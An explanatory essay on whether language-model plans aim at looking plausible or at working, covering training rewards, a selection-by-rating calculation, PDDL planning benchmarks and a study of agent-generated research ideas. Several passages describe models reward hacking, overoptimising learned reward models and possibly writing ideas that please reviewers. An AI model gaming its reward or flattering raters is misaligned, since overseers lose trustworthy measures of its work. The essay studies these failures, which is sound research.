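# Language models as planners: plausible plans, actual results, and the strategic decisions people should keep

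## What it means to aim at a plausible plan or at a result

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request. People ask them for plans, such as the moves that solve a puzzle, the next experiment for a laboratory, a strategy for a company, or options for a military commander. A plan is a set of actions proposed to reach a stated goal. Its plausibility is how right it looks to a reader or rater before anyone carries it out. Its outcome is what happens when someone carries it out, measured against the stated goal. Researchers have tested whether the models' plans succeed or only read well, and their findings differ by task and by the age of the model.

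Suppose a small maker of bicycle locks asks a chatbot for a plan to sell in a neighbouring country and turn a profit there within two years. Insurers in that country pay theft claims only for locks on an approved list, and getting a new lock on the list takes nine months. One six-page answer gives the size of the market, sorts customers into four groups, recommends partnerships with large retailers, and sets the launch for month three, with an advertising budget and a table of risks. Another answer, half a page long, recommends applying for approval now and spending nothing on advertising until it arrives. Meanwhile, the company would leave two hundred locks with repair shops near the border, and give up the idea if fewer than half had sold by spring. Most readers who have never heard of the list will prefer the longer plan. If the company follows it, its locks will reach shops six months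 before insurers accept them, and it will spend its advertising budget during those six months.

Someone in the trade would notice the missing approval at once, so a plan's plausibility depends on who is reading it. Luck can also make a sound plan fail or a careless one succeed. A plan's true value is therefore the outcome it would bring on average if the company could try it many times, though companies usually get only one try.

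### What each stage of training rewards

Which of the two answers a model tends to write depends partly on its training, which happens in stages that reward different things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as the first stage, in which a network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. This favors output that resembles text people have already written. If asked for a market-entry plan, a model with no further training will follow the usual pattern of such documents. Probably few of the plans on the web come with a record of how they turned out. But the web also holds accounts of failed launches, repair manuals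 and worked proofs, and predicting those well takes some knowledge of what works.

Approval training rewards a model for answers that a human or model judge rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The researchers started from the observation that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Forty contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. They then adjusted the language model until its answers scored well with the reward model.

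The contractors ranked answers by reading them. One of the paper's sample requests asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and a contractor can judge whether the ideas sound sensible without anyone trying them. Their approval was still informative. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. A rater can catch that kind of error by comparing the answer with the supplied text, but nothing in the plan would reveal the nine-month wait for the insurers' list.

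Outcome training rewards a model for results that someone or something has checked, such as a program that passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows the procedure in detail. For each question the system draws 16 answers from the model. A fixed rule then scores them: for a mathematics problem, whether the final answer is correct; for a programming problem, whether the code passes a prepared set of tests. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, has the same weight.) Each answer then gets an advantage, which says how far it stands above or below the others in its group:

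A = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct one earns 1 point, the mean score is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training step then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, regardless of how well their reasoning reads. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, so the question provides no training signal about correctness.

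The developers kept learned reward models away from these problems because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. But they had little choice but to use a reward model for requests that no rule can score. The one in the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1 was built from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. The developers used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use risked more hacking. Over that stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 78.1 to 79.8. The comparison is rough because earlier stages had already trained the model heavily on mathematics, but it shows that a model judge's approval can rise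 a lot while checked results hardly change.

No rule can score a plan for selling locks abroad. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a model under approval training soon learns to game the reward model, and that real rewards, the equivalent of winning a game, are very hard to get for open-ended tasks. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage. By December 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) also quoted, Karpathy was describing training on checkable rewards as the year's major new stage, with mathematics and code puzzles as his examples. The DeepSeek paper also describes dependable rewards as hard to build for tasks such as writing. Entering a foreign market adds two obstacles, since the result takes years to arrive and arrives only once.

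Outcome training also relies on a stand-in for the real goal. A program can pass every test its developers thought of and still fail its users. This gap is usually narrower and easier to find than the gap between a reader's approval and a company's profit.

### Training target, computation and skill

When applied to a language model, "aim" can refer to the answers that training rewarded or to the computation that produces an answer now. Developers know the rewards, at least for their own models, but only experiments can show what the network does with a new request.

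A network may work differently from what its training objective suggests. Training on prediction alone can produce something like calculation, because a network predicting the next move in the record of a chess game does better if it keeps track of where the pieces stand. A network rewarded for correct answers may have found a shortcut that works only on the training problems. Many current models write out pages of steps before they answer, often noting what would follow from each option, but those steps are also text, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

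A commentary in Scientific American goes further, arguing that a language model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and cannot check its output against the world. It uses the term "epistemia" for the mistake readers make when they accept linguistic plausibility as a substitute for truth. The warning to readers is sound, but the claim about models is too strong to apply to every system built on them. A coding system that runs its program, reads the error message and changes the program is checking its output against something outside the text, whether or not it has beliefs. The commentary's description fits much better where no such check exists, as with the lock company.

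A model can also write a bad plan because it has the right target but too little skill. If the chatbot had searched for the launch most likely to make a profit but lacked the fact about the insurers, the six-page plan would have failed in the same way. A reader can't tell these two faults apart from a single plan, but can to some extent by comparing many. Mistakes from lack of skill tend to vary in direction, and some make a plan look worse than it is. Mistakes from a wrong target are skewed toward whatever readers like, such as early launch dates and confident growth figures. More knowledge and longer calculation reduce mistakes from lack of skill, but a more capable model that aims at approval may write a plan whose remaining gaps are harder to see.

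### What choosing by rating buys

How much does it matter that a rating is imperfect? A small calculation gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose the lock company collects 100 plans, has an adviser rate each one and picks the highest. Call a plan's rating U and its true value V. Put both on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them, from 0 (the rating tells nothing) to 1 (the rating is the value). If U and V are jointly normal, meaning that the plans form an oval cloud around a straight line when plotted, then

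V = r × U + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is everything about the plan's value that the rating misses, with an average of 0 whatever the rating. For plans with a rating of u, the second term averages out, and

E[V given U = u] = r × u

The next step is to calculate the expected rating of the top-rated plan. No simple exact formula exists, so Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. The mathematician John Cook gives it as an integral, which for n plans is n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other plans rate below x. For 100 plans, the answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, the expected true value of that plan is 0.3 × 2.5, or about 0.75, whereas an adviser who could see true values would find a plan worth about 2.5 on average.

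| Number of plans | Rating of the best-rated plan | Its expected true value if r = 0.3 | if r = 0.6 | if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 3.46 |

All values are in standard deviations above the average plan. The highest-rated plan comes first partly because of its quality and partly because of anything else that raises the adviser's rating. At r = 0.3, a plan rated 2.5 still has about a one in five chance of being worse than average. Adding candidates widens the gap between the top plan's rating and its value, from 1.75 standard deviations with 100 plans to 2.7 with 10,000.

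Picking the best plan is harder still. With two plans, the higher-rated one is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 60% at r = 0.3. With 100 plans, Gwern's simulations show that the correlation must be about 0.91 for the top-rated plan to have an even chance of being the best. Gwern also cautions that a measure can be useful even when its top-rated plan is not the best one. The table shows this, since the expected value of the chosen plan rises in every column as the number of plans grows.

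People disagree about whether this shortfall counts as a failure. It is often described as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on an online forum, objects that the shortfall is only the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and that the law should refer to problems beyond that error. The objection is correct for the calculation above. A company that knows only the ratings can do no better than choose the highest, provided it budgets for 0.75 rather than 2.5.

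The calculation favors ratings, though, partly because it assumes that their errors are normal, which makes wild overestimates extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this assumption matters a great deal. When the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a long tail, so that a few plans get enormously inflated ratings, a hard search for the top rating can find mostly those plans. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The table cannot show this harm, because with normal errors and a positive r the expected value never falls.

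The calculation also assumes that r is the same for all plans, including the most extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives choosing basketball players by height alone as an example of the mild shortfall. It contrasts this with cases where optimisation pushes beyond the range in which the correlation held. A plan with slightly more detail than usual may well come from more thought, but one with forty pages of detail may come from a system that has learned that detail raises its score.

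Using the rating as a reward may also lower r. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats separately the case where the model being rated actively manipulates its rating. It describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this, and cautions that its results might not hold once models can. The 100 plans also have to be independent of one another. A hundred answers from one chatbot to one request will share many ideas and omissions, so they offer less choice than their number suggests. If they all omit the insurers' list, rating them cannot produce a plan that includes it.

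The value r = 0.3 is only an illustration. Finding the real value for a given kind of plan requires rating many such plans, carrying them out, and comparing the ratings with the results.

### What makes a decision strategic

That comparison is hardest to make for strategic decisions, which are choices of goals or direction that are hard to reverse and whose results come late and are hard to interpret. The lock company's decision whether to enter the new country is strategic, but its decision about which repair shops get the two hundred locks is not, because it can move the locks next week and will know by spring how they sold.

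Management scholars have reached similar definitions. In *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, Van den Steen (2013) defines a strategy as the smallest set of core choices that best guides the other choices, and his model examines how irreversibility and uncertainty affect which decisions belong in that set. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* describes a strategic decision as interdependent with other decisions made at the same time, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions at other times. This interdependence is a large part of why the results are hard to interpret. If the locks sell badly, the cause may be the plan, a rival's price cut, or a product change that the company made in the same month, and nobody can rerun the year with only the plan changed.

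In *The four categories of decision making*, Phil Rosenzweig, who teaches strategy at the business school IMD, calls decisions strategic only when people can influence the result and have to outperform rivals. He argues that winning in such cases requires a degree of commitment that looks excessive by some definitions. If he is right, a plan's plausibility can improve its result, because a plan that convinces the people who must carry it out may work better for that reason. This helps only with what effort can change, and even the most committed sales team could not have shortened the nine-month wait.

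### Four tests

Readers can't tell from a plan how it will turn out, so researchers must find out indirectly what a model is aiming at. Four tests recur in the experiments. Researchers use renaming and changed facts to examine how a model arrives at a plan, and comparisons with results and with a simple rule to examine what the plan achieves.

1. Does the plan stay valid when familiar words are removed? A plan is valid if every step is possible when its turn comes and the last step leaves the goal reached. In a formal puzzle a verifier, a program separate from the planner, can check this completely. The experimenter replaces words such as "block" and "stack" with nonsense words and leaves the rules as they were. A planner that works from the rules should lose nothing, and one that relies on resemblance to familiar puzzles should do worse. A small loss is weak evidence, because nonsense is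 harder to keep track of for people as well.

2. Does a high rating before execution predict the result? This test estimates r directly. It requires ratings on record before anyone knows the results, and it requires people to carry out some of the low-rated plans too. If they try only the favourites, the ratings hardly vary and the correlation will usually look lower than it is.

3. Does the advice change when the relevant facts change? Tell the chatbot about the insurers' list, then tell it that approval takes two weeks, and the launch date should move. Change only the company's name or the order in which the options appear, and the recommendation should stay where it was. The test is cheap, since nobody has to carry anything out, and it suits business advice for that reason. Advice can respond to all the right facts and still be wrong, so a pass counts for less than a failure.

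4. Does the planner beat a simple rule when results accumulate? The yardstick is a rule-based baseline, a fixed and simple policy with no language model in it, such as reordering stock whenever it falls below a month's sales. Over hundreds of simulated days, small errors compound and postponed costs come due, so a plan that looked good in the first week has time to fail. Two choices by the experimenter affect the verdict: how closely the simulation follows a real business, and how good the simple rule is. A model that beats a poor rule may have shown very little.

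## Formal planning puzzles, where every plan can be checked

Formal planning puzzles suit the renaming test because a verifier can check every plan. Researchers write such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that dates from 1998. A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

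### A puzzle with three blocks

Suppose a robot hand can hold one block at a time. Block C stands on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is free if nothing stands on it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and free; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
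| Unstack x from y | x is on y and free; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is free |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and free; the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is free | x is on y and free; y is no longer free; the hand is empty |

In PDDL, the first of these looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
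  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A verifier stores the current situation as a set of facts, s. It looks up the preconditions of the first action in s and, if they all hold, calculates the next situation:

s′ = (s − facts the action makes false) ∪ facts the action makes true

It then does the same for each later action in turn and checks that the final set contains every fact in the goal.

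One plan for the tower is to unstack C from A and put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B, then pick up B and stack it on C. The plan fails at the fifth action because the hand can't pick up B while A is on top of it. It still reads well because it clears C off A first and then handles both halves of the goal in order. The same six actions make a valid plan if B goes onto C before A goes onto B.

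*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives a real example in its 2026 version. The puzzle starts from the same arrangement, but the goal takes only two actions: pick up B and stack it on C. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, answered with four actions: pick up C, stack C on A, stack B on C, stack A on B. The first action fails because C is on A, and the hand can pick up a block only from the table.

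Programs called classical planners have solved such puzzles for decades. They search through the situations that the actions can lead to, using estimates of the distance to the goal to decide which to explore first. They treat the names of the blocks and actions as arbitrary labels.

### The findings of 2022 to 2024

Much of the early evidence on language models came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of tests built from the puzzles that planning researchers use in their competitions. Each prompt gave the rules in plain English, one solved puzzle and a new puzzle to solve, and a program checked the model's answer. On 600 block puzzles, GPT-4 produced 206 valid plans (34.3%), while an older model from the InstructGPT line produced 41.

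Results on the easier exercises in the set suggest why. Given a situation and a series of possible actions, GPT-4 correctly predicted the resulting situation in 191 of 600 cases. A planner that loses track of the blocks can't tell which action is possible next. In another exercise, GPT-4 was shown a solved puzzle and had to solve the same puzzle with the parts of its goal in a different order. It could have copied the plan from the prompt, but it succeeded in only 461 of 600 cases.

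PlanBench also includes disguised versions of its puzzles, which use misleading words or random strings as names. A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), looked more closely at how the models of the time failed. According to Armony and colleagues, the models did worse on the disguised puzzles, which suggested that they relied on what the words meant. The models seemed to draw more on text about stacking things than on the rules they were given.

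*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined whether a model can correct its plan by reviewing it and trying again. According to the summary in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), the 2024 paper found that models struggle substantially to correct themselves on planning tasks, and that writing out their reasoning first helps only a little. The approach had seemed reasonable because a conventional program can check a plan with much less work than it takes to find one.

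The PlanBench figures show how little a weak checker can add. GPT-4 judged 352 of 600 given plans correctly (58.6%), though a rejection counted only if it also named a real fault. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that GPT-4 judged valid and invalid plans equally well, at that rate. If it wrote valid plans 34.3% of the time and kept only those it approved, the share of valid plans among the ones it kept would be

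(0.343 × 0.586) / (0.343 × 0.586 + 0.657 × 0.414) ≈ 0.42

So the review would raise the share of valid plans from 34% to 42%. With a sound verifier the share is 100%, and the model can try again after each rejection. If the attempts were independent, five of them would solve 1 − 0.657⁵, or 88%, of the puzzles. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails on a hard puzzle once will often fail on it again. Still, the attempts take little compute, and the verifier lets no invalid plan through.

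Kambhampati and colleagues based a proposal on this difference in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests plans and external verifiers test them. The guarantee of correctness comes from the verifiers, so the model only has to suggest good candidates.

By early 2025, the first half of that title was already too strong a claim for some puzzles. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from five domains, each a family of puzzles with the same actions and rules. The two best models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. They did well at stacking blocks and running an elevator, but badly at mixing drinks and tidying a room, where the planner has to keep track of many objects that get in each other's way. Goebel and Zips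 could not tell whether the successes came from reasoning or from solutions the models had met in training.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) designed a harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. They report that PlanBench's block puzzles have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. A later version of the study covers models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

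Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL, a standard independent validator, checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. The models were compared with three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. A second round of the comparison replaced all the names with random strings.

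| Planner or model | Tasks solved out of 360 | With names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 behaves as the early critics described. It solves a few tasks, but none once the names are removed. GPT-5 loses about a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths, so both still benefit considerably from the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only 5.7%, and it's hard to see how a model could solve 231 of these tasks by matching them to familiar sentences. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over its predecessors probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning.

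The lead over the best classical planner is less secure. It amounts to 11 tasks, from one attempt at each, and it varies greatly by domain:

| Domain | What the plan has to do | Best of the three classical planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | Did it recognise the disguised domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
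| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images and send data | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
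| Total | | 253 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini's advantage comes largely from serving sandwiches and tightening nuts, two domains where nearly the same short routine repeats many times. On the rovers it solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA. The total of 253 also means that running all three classical planners on every task would solve at least that many, more than any of the models did. "Rival" in the paper's title is therefore fair, but the scores don't show that language models have overtaken the older programs in general.

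Random names don't rule out memory, because a model may recognise a puzzle by its structure. The researchers checked Gemini's written reasoning for signs of this. With every name scrambled, the model still regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but it never identified the other four domains. Scrambling reduced the number of solved tasks by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If the model's success came from recognising the puzzles, the unrecognised domains should have lost far more. Individual domains also moved by a few tasks in either direction, with Transport rising from 30 to 34, so differences of that size mean little.

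This is good evidence against simple recall, but the model may have recognised a domain without writing that it did. Familiarity can also help on a new task, because a planner that has learned a general method for the domain only has to apply it. On block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers, a well-known method that always works but often wastes moves. Applying it to hundreds of blocks still requires the model to track where each one is, which GPT-4 couldn't do with five blocks.

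Even where a language model matches a classical planner's score, it uses orders of magnitude more energy and takes far longer. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds for tasks they could solve. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini used even more computation on disguised tasks, writing much longer reasoning and sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. A classical planner remains the obvious choice for solving a task already written in PDDL.

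### How far the result reaches

The claim that language models can't plan is false for these tasks. The 2024 proposal to pair models with verifiers still holds up, because Corrêa and colleagues did exactly that, using VAL as the verifier and allowing a single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, but a language model can return a complete plan with an impossible step in the middle, which someone without VAL would have to find by hand. The researchers also acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

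Later results are less favorable to the models, though some are hard to interpret. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in a block puzzle while keeping the rules and the shortest plans the same. The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, so the drop came entirely from malformed and impossible actions. In the larger comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell far less on disguised tasks, and it reasoned at much greater length on them, so longer reasoning may partly make up for the loss of meaningful names.

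In the 2026 version of their 2025 study, Armony and colleagues tested eight newer models between June and September, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action, and they see no clear evidence that the models track the situation as they write. But half of the eight were small open models, and about a third of the 16,000 expected plans were missing because the model timed out or gave no usable answer.

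The prompts cause a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% of the larger block puzzles when they were written in PDDL, and 90% when a plain-English prompt had it write down the situation after each action. When a plain-English prompt gave only one solved example, it solved none, and almost every plan failed at its first action. Yet with the same kind of prompt it solved every three-block puzzle. Writing down the situation may well help, but a drop from 90% to zero also raises the suspicion of a fault in the prompt's wording or in the program that read the answers. Failures of that kind would inflate the 58.3%. Whatever the cause, a single score for "planning ability" depends heavily on how the question is worded.

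In the same study, the researchers tried simple repairs on invalid plans, such as reordering the actions or swapping object names throughout. On the shortest problems, the repairs raised the share of valid plans by 27.6% for models from 2025, but by only 11.1% for models from 2026. Plans that become valid after a name swap look like adapted copies of the solution to a similar puzzle, so the newer models may be copying less. In a domain about pointing satellites at targets, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans contained no impossible step but only 39% reached the goal, so someone watching the plans run would notice most of the failures only at the end.

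All of these tests state the rules in full, in PDDL or English, but *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) withheld them. Its 106 test problems describe the setting, objects, start and goal in ordinary language and name the available actions, but the model has to work out when each action is possible. In one domain, a robot arm sorts colored rings on pegs, and the description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved up to 74.5% of the problems when asked for a plan directly, and 89.6% when it wrote the rules in PDDL and a classical planner did the planning. The second method also handled the largest problems, where direct planning had failed. These figures come from one run per problem, and some weaker models failed almost completely with the second method because they couldn't write correct PDDL.

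With the second method, the risk is an error in the description rather than in the plan. A classical planner guarantees that its plan is valid under the rules it receives, but if the model leaves out the rule about stacked rings, the planner can return a plan that pulls out the bottom ring first. In 9 of the 106 problems, the system delivered a plan that failed in the real task. To catch such errors, the system has a model compare each plan with the plain-language description and flag anything that looks impossible. Without this review, the system solved 73 problems instead of 95, and its success rate on the ring puzzles fell from 93% to 40%, although it did slightly better on the Tower of Hanoi. Review by a model is therefore useful when there is no formal rule to check against, but a sound verifier is better when one is available.

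The lock company's planning problem is harder than the robot arm's. Its planner would need a rule that shops can't sell a lock to insured customers until it is on the approved list, but nothing in the goal or the list of actions suggests that rule. Without it, a plan to launch in month three is valid.

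## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

A research idea is also a plan, since it proposes a series of experiments meant to produce a better method. No verifier can check such a plan on paper, but researchers can carry it out and compare the result with earlier ratings, which is the second of the four tests. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports this test on 43 ideas.

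### Forty-three projects

The ideas came from the group's earlier study, in which experts in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) competed with an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to complete a task. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Both proposed new prompting methods, or ways of wording requests so that a language model answers better. The ideas covered seven topics, including social bias, safety and coding, and had to be feasible within three months. Expert reviewers scored the written ideas without knowing who had produced them.

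For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each chose some topics and received a randomly assigned idea on one of them. Nineteen got an expert's idea and 24 got one from the model. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

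| Score from 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after | p-value for the difference in change | p-value for the difference in final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

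A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but those differences are not significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but counting this way overstates the evidence because four bad reviews of one project are evidence of only one failed project.

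On effectiveness, the two changes in score differ by 1.83 points, because the model's ideas led by 1.17 before they were carried out and trailed by 0.66 afterward. The lead is well supported, but the deficit may be due to chance. The model's apparent advantage disappeared, but it remains unclear whether its ideas were actually worse.

Neither group scored well in absolute terms. An effectiveness score of 5 means mixed results, and an overall score of 4 means a major conference would reject the paper. The study presents eight randomly selected projects with overall scores from 2.3 to 5.3, and ideas from both groups were near the top.

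The study also gives direct estimates of r, the correlation between a plan's rating and its value. For effectiveness, the scores given before and after the ideas were carried out correlate at 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the experts'. For excitement, the correlation among the model's ideas is −0.32, so the ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to get lower scores afterward. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few ideas, and a true r of 0.3 for effectiveness would fit the data for both groups. The final scores are also opinions, though better informed, and disagreement among reviewers pulls the correlation toward zero.

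### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation is that the researchers spoiled the model's ideas while carrying them out. Reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.48 for the experts' ideas and 6.42 for the model's) and gave the code the same average score. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments. They spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours, compared with 113 for the experts') but knew the topics of the model's ideas slightly better.

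Only the model's ideas had their human judges replaced by a program. The agent often proposed studies judged by native speakers or other experts, which the researchers could not afford, so they used a program instead in six projects. One of these ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had received high excitement scores largely because it promised to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. Leaving out all six projects did not change the overall result, so this substitution accounts for only a small part of the drop.

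Si and colleagues put more weight on what the reviewers looked at. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the ideas were carried out, almost every reviewer considered the measured performance. "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, hardly improved on prompting the model to show empathy. Reviewers at this stage also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and poor choices of metric, which reviewers of the written ideas had rarely mentioned.

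This explains why scores can fall after execution, but the same stricter standard applied to the experts' ideas, and their effectiveness scores barely changed. The model's ideas must have had more weaknesses that readers could not see on paper, or gained more from readers' willingness to assume success. The analysis of the reviews does not distinguish between the two.

### Did the model write for its reviewers?

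One plausible explanation for the skew is that the model had learned to produce ideas that reviewers like, though there could be others. The direction of the errors fits this explanation, since lack of skill alone should make some ideas look worse than they are. The unaffordable studies with native speakers also fit, since they pleased readers and the agent didn't have to pay for them.

Selection is the most serious alternative explanation, since items picked for their high scores normally score lower the second time. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within topics, so their assignment did not cause the drop. But the agent had already selected ideas in the earlier study, where it wrote about 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The experts surely discarded some ideas too, but not thousands. If the agent's ranking favored ideas that read well, the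 top ideas would be overrated, as in the earlier calculation with 100 plans, even if the model had no tendency to flatter readers when it wrote them. The complete system would still have favored plausibility, but a better ranking might fix the problem without a new model.

The reviewers were active researchers in the field, and their ratings of other experts' ideas were about right on average but failed to pick out the better ones. A planner that sincerely tried to find effective methods would face the same difficulty, because much of what decides the result doesn't appear in a written proposal. The experts who supplied ideas may have had an advantage because they had seen projects fail, which would have helped them leave out methods that sound good but rarely work.

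The evidence covers 24 ideas about prompting, all from one agent whose underlying model is two years old. It is good evidence that expert readers overrated that agent's ideas, but weak evidence about why, and it is not enough to determine how newer models perform.

### Newer models

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with a program that writes the code for an idea and runs the experiment. They collected ideas from GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus for two tasks: improving a method for training a small model on mathematics problems, and training a different small model faster.

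On the mathematics task, the existing method reached an accuracy of 48.0%. Each model wrote 500 ideas over ten rounds in which the program showed it earlier results. Ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, so the average idea lowered accuracy slightly. The best ones reached between 60.0% and 67.4%, but running the experiments was the only way to identify them.

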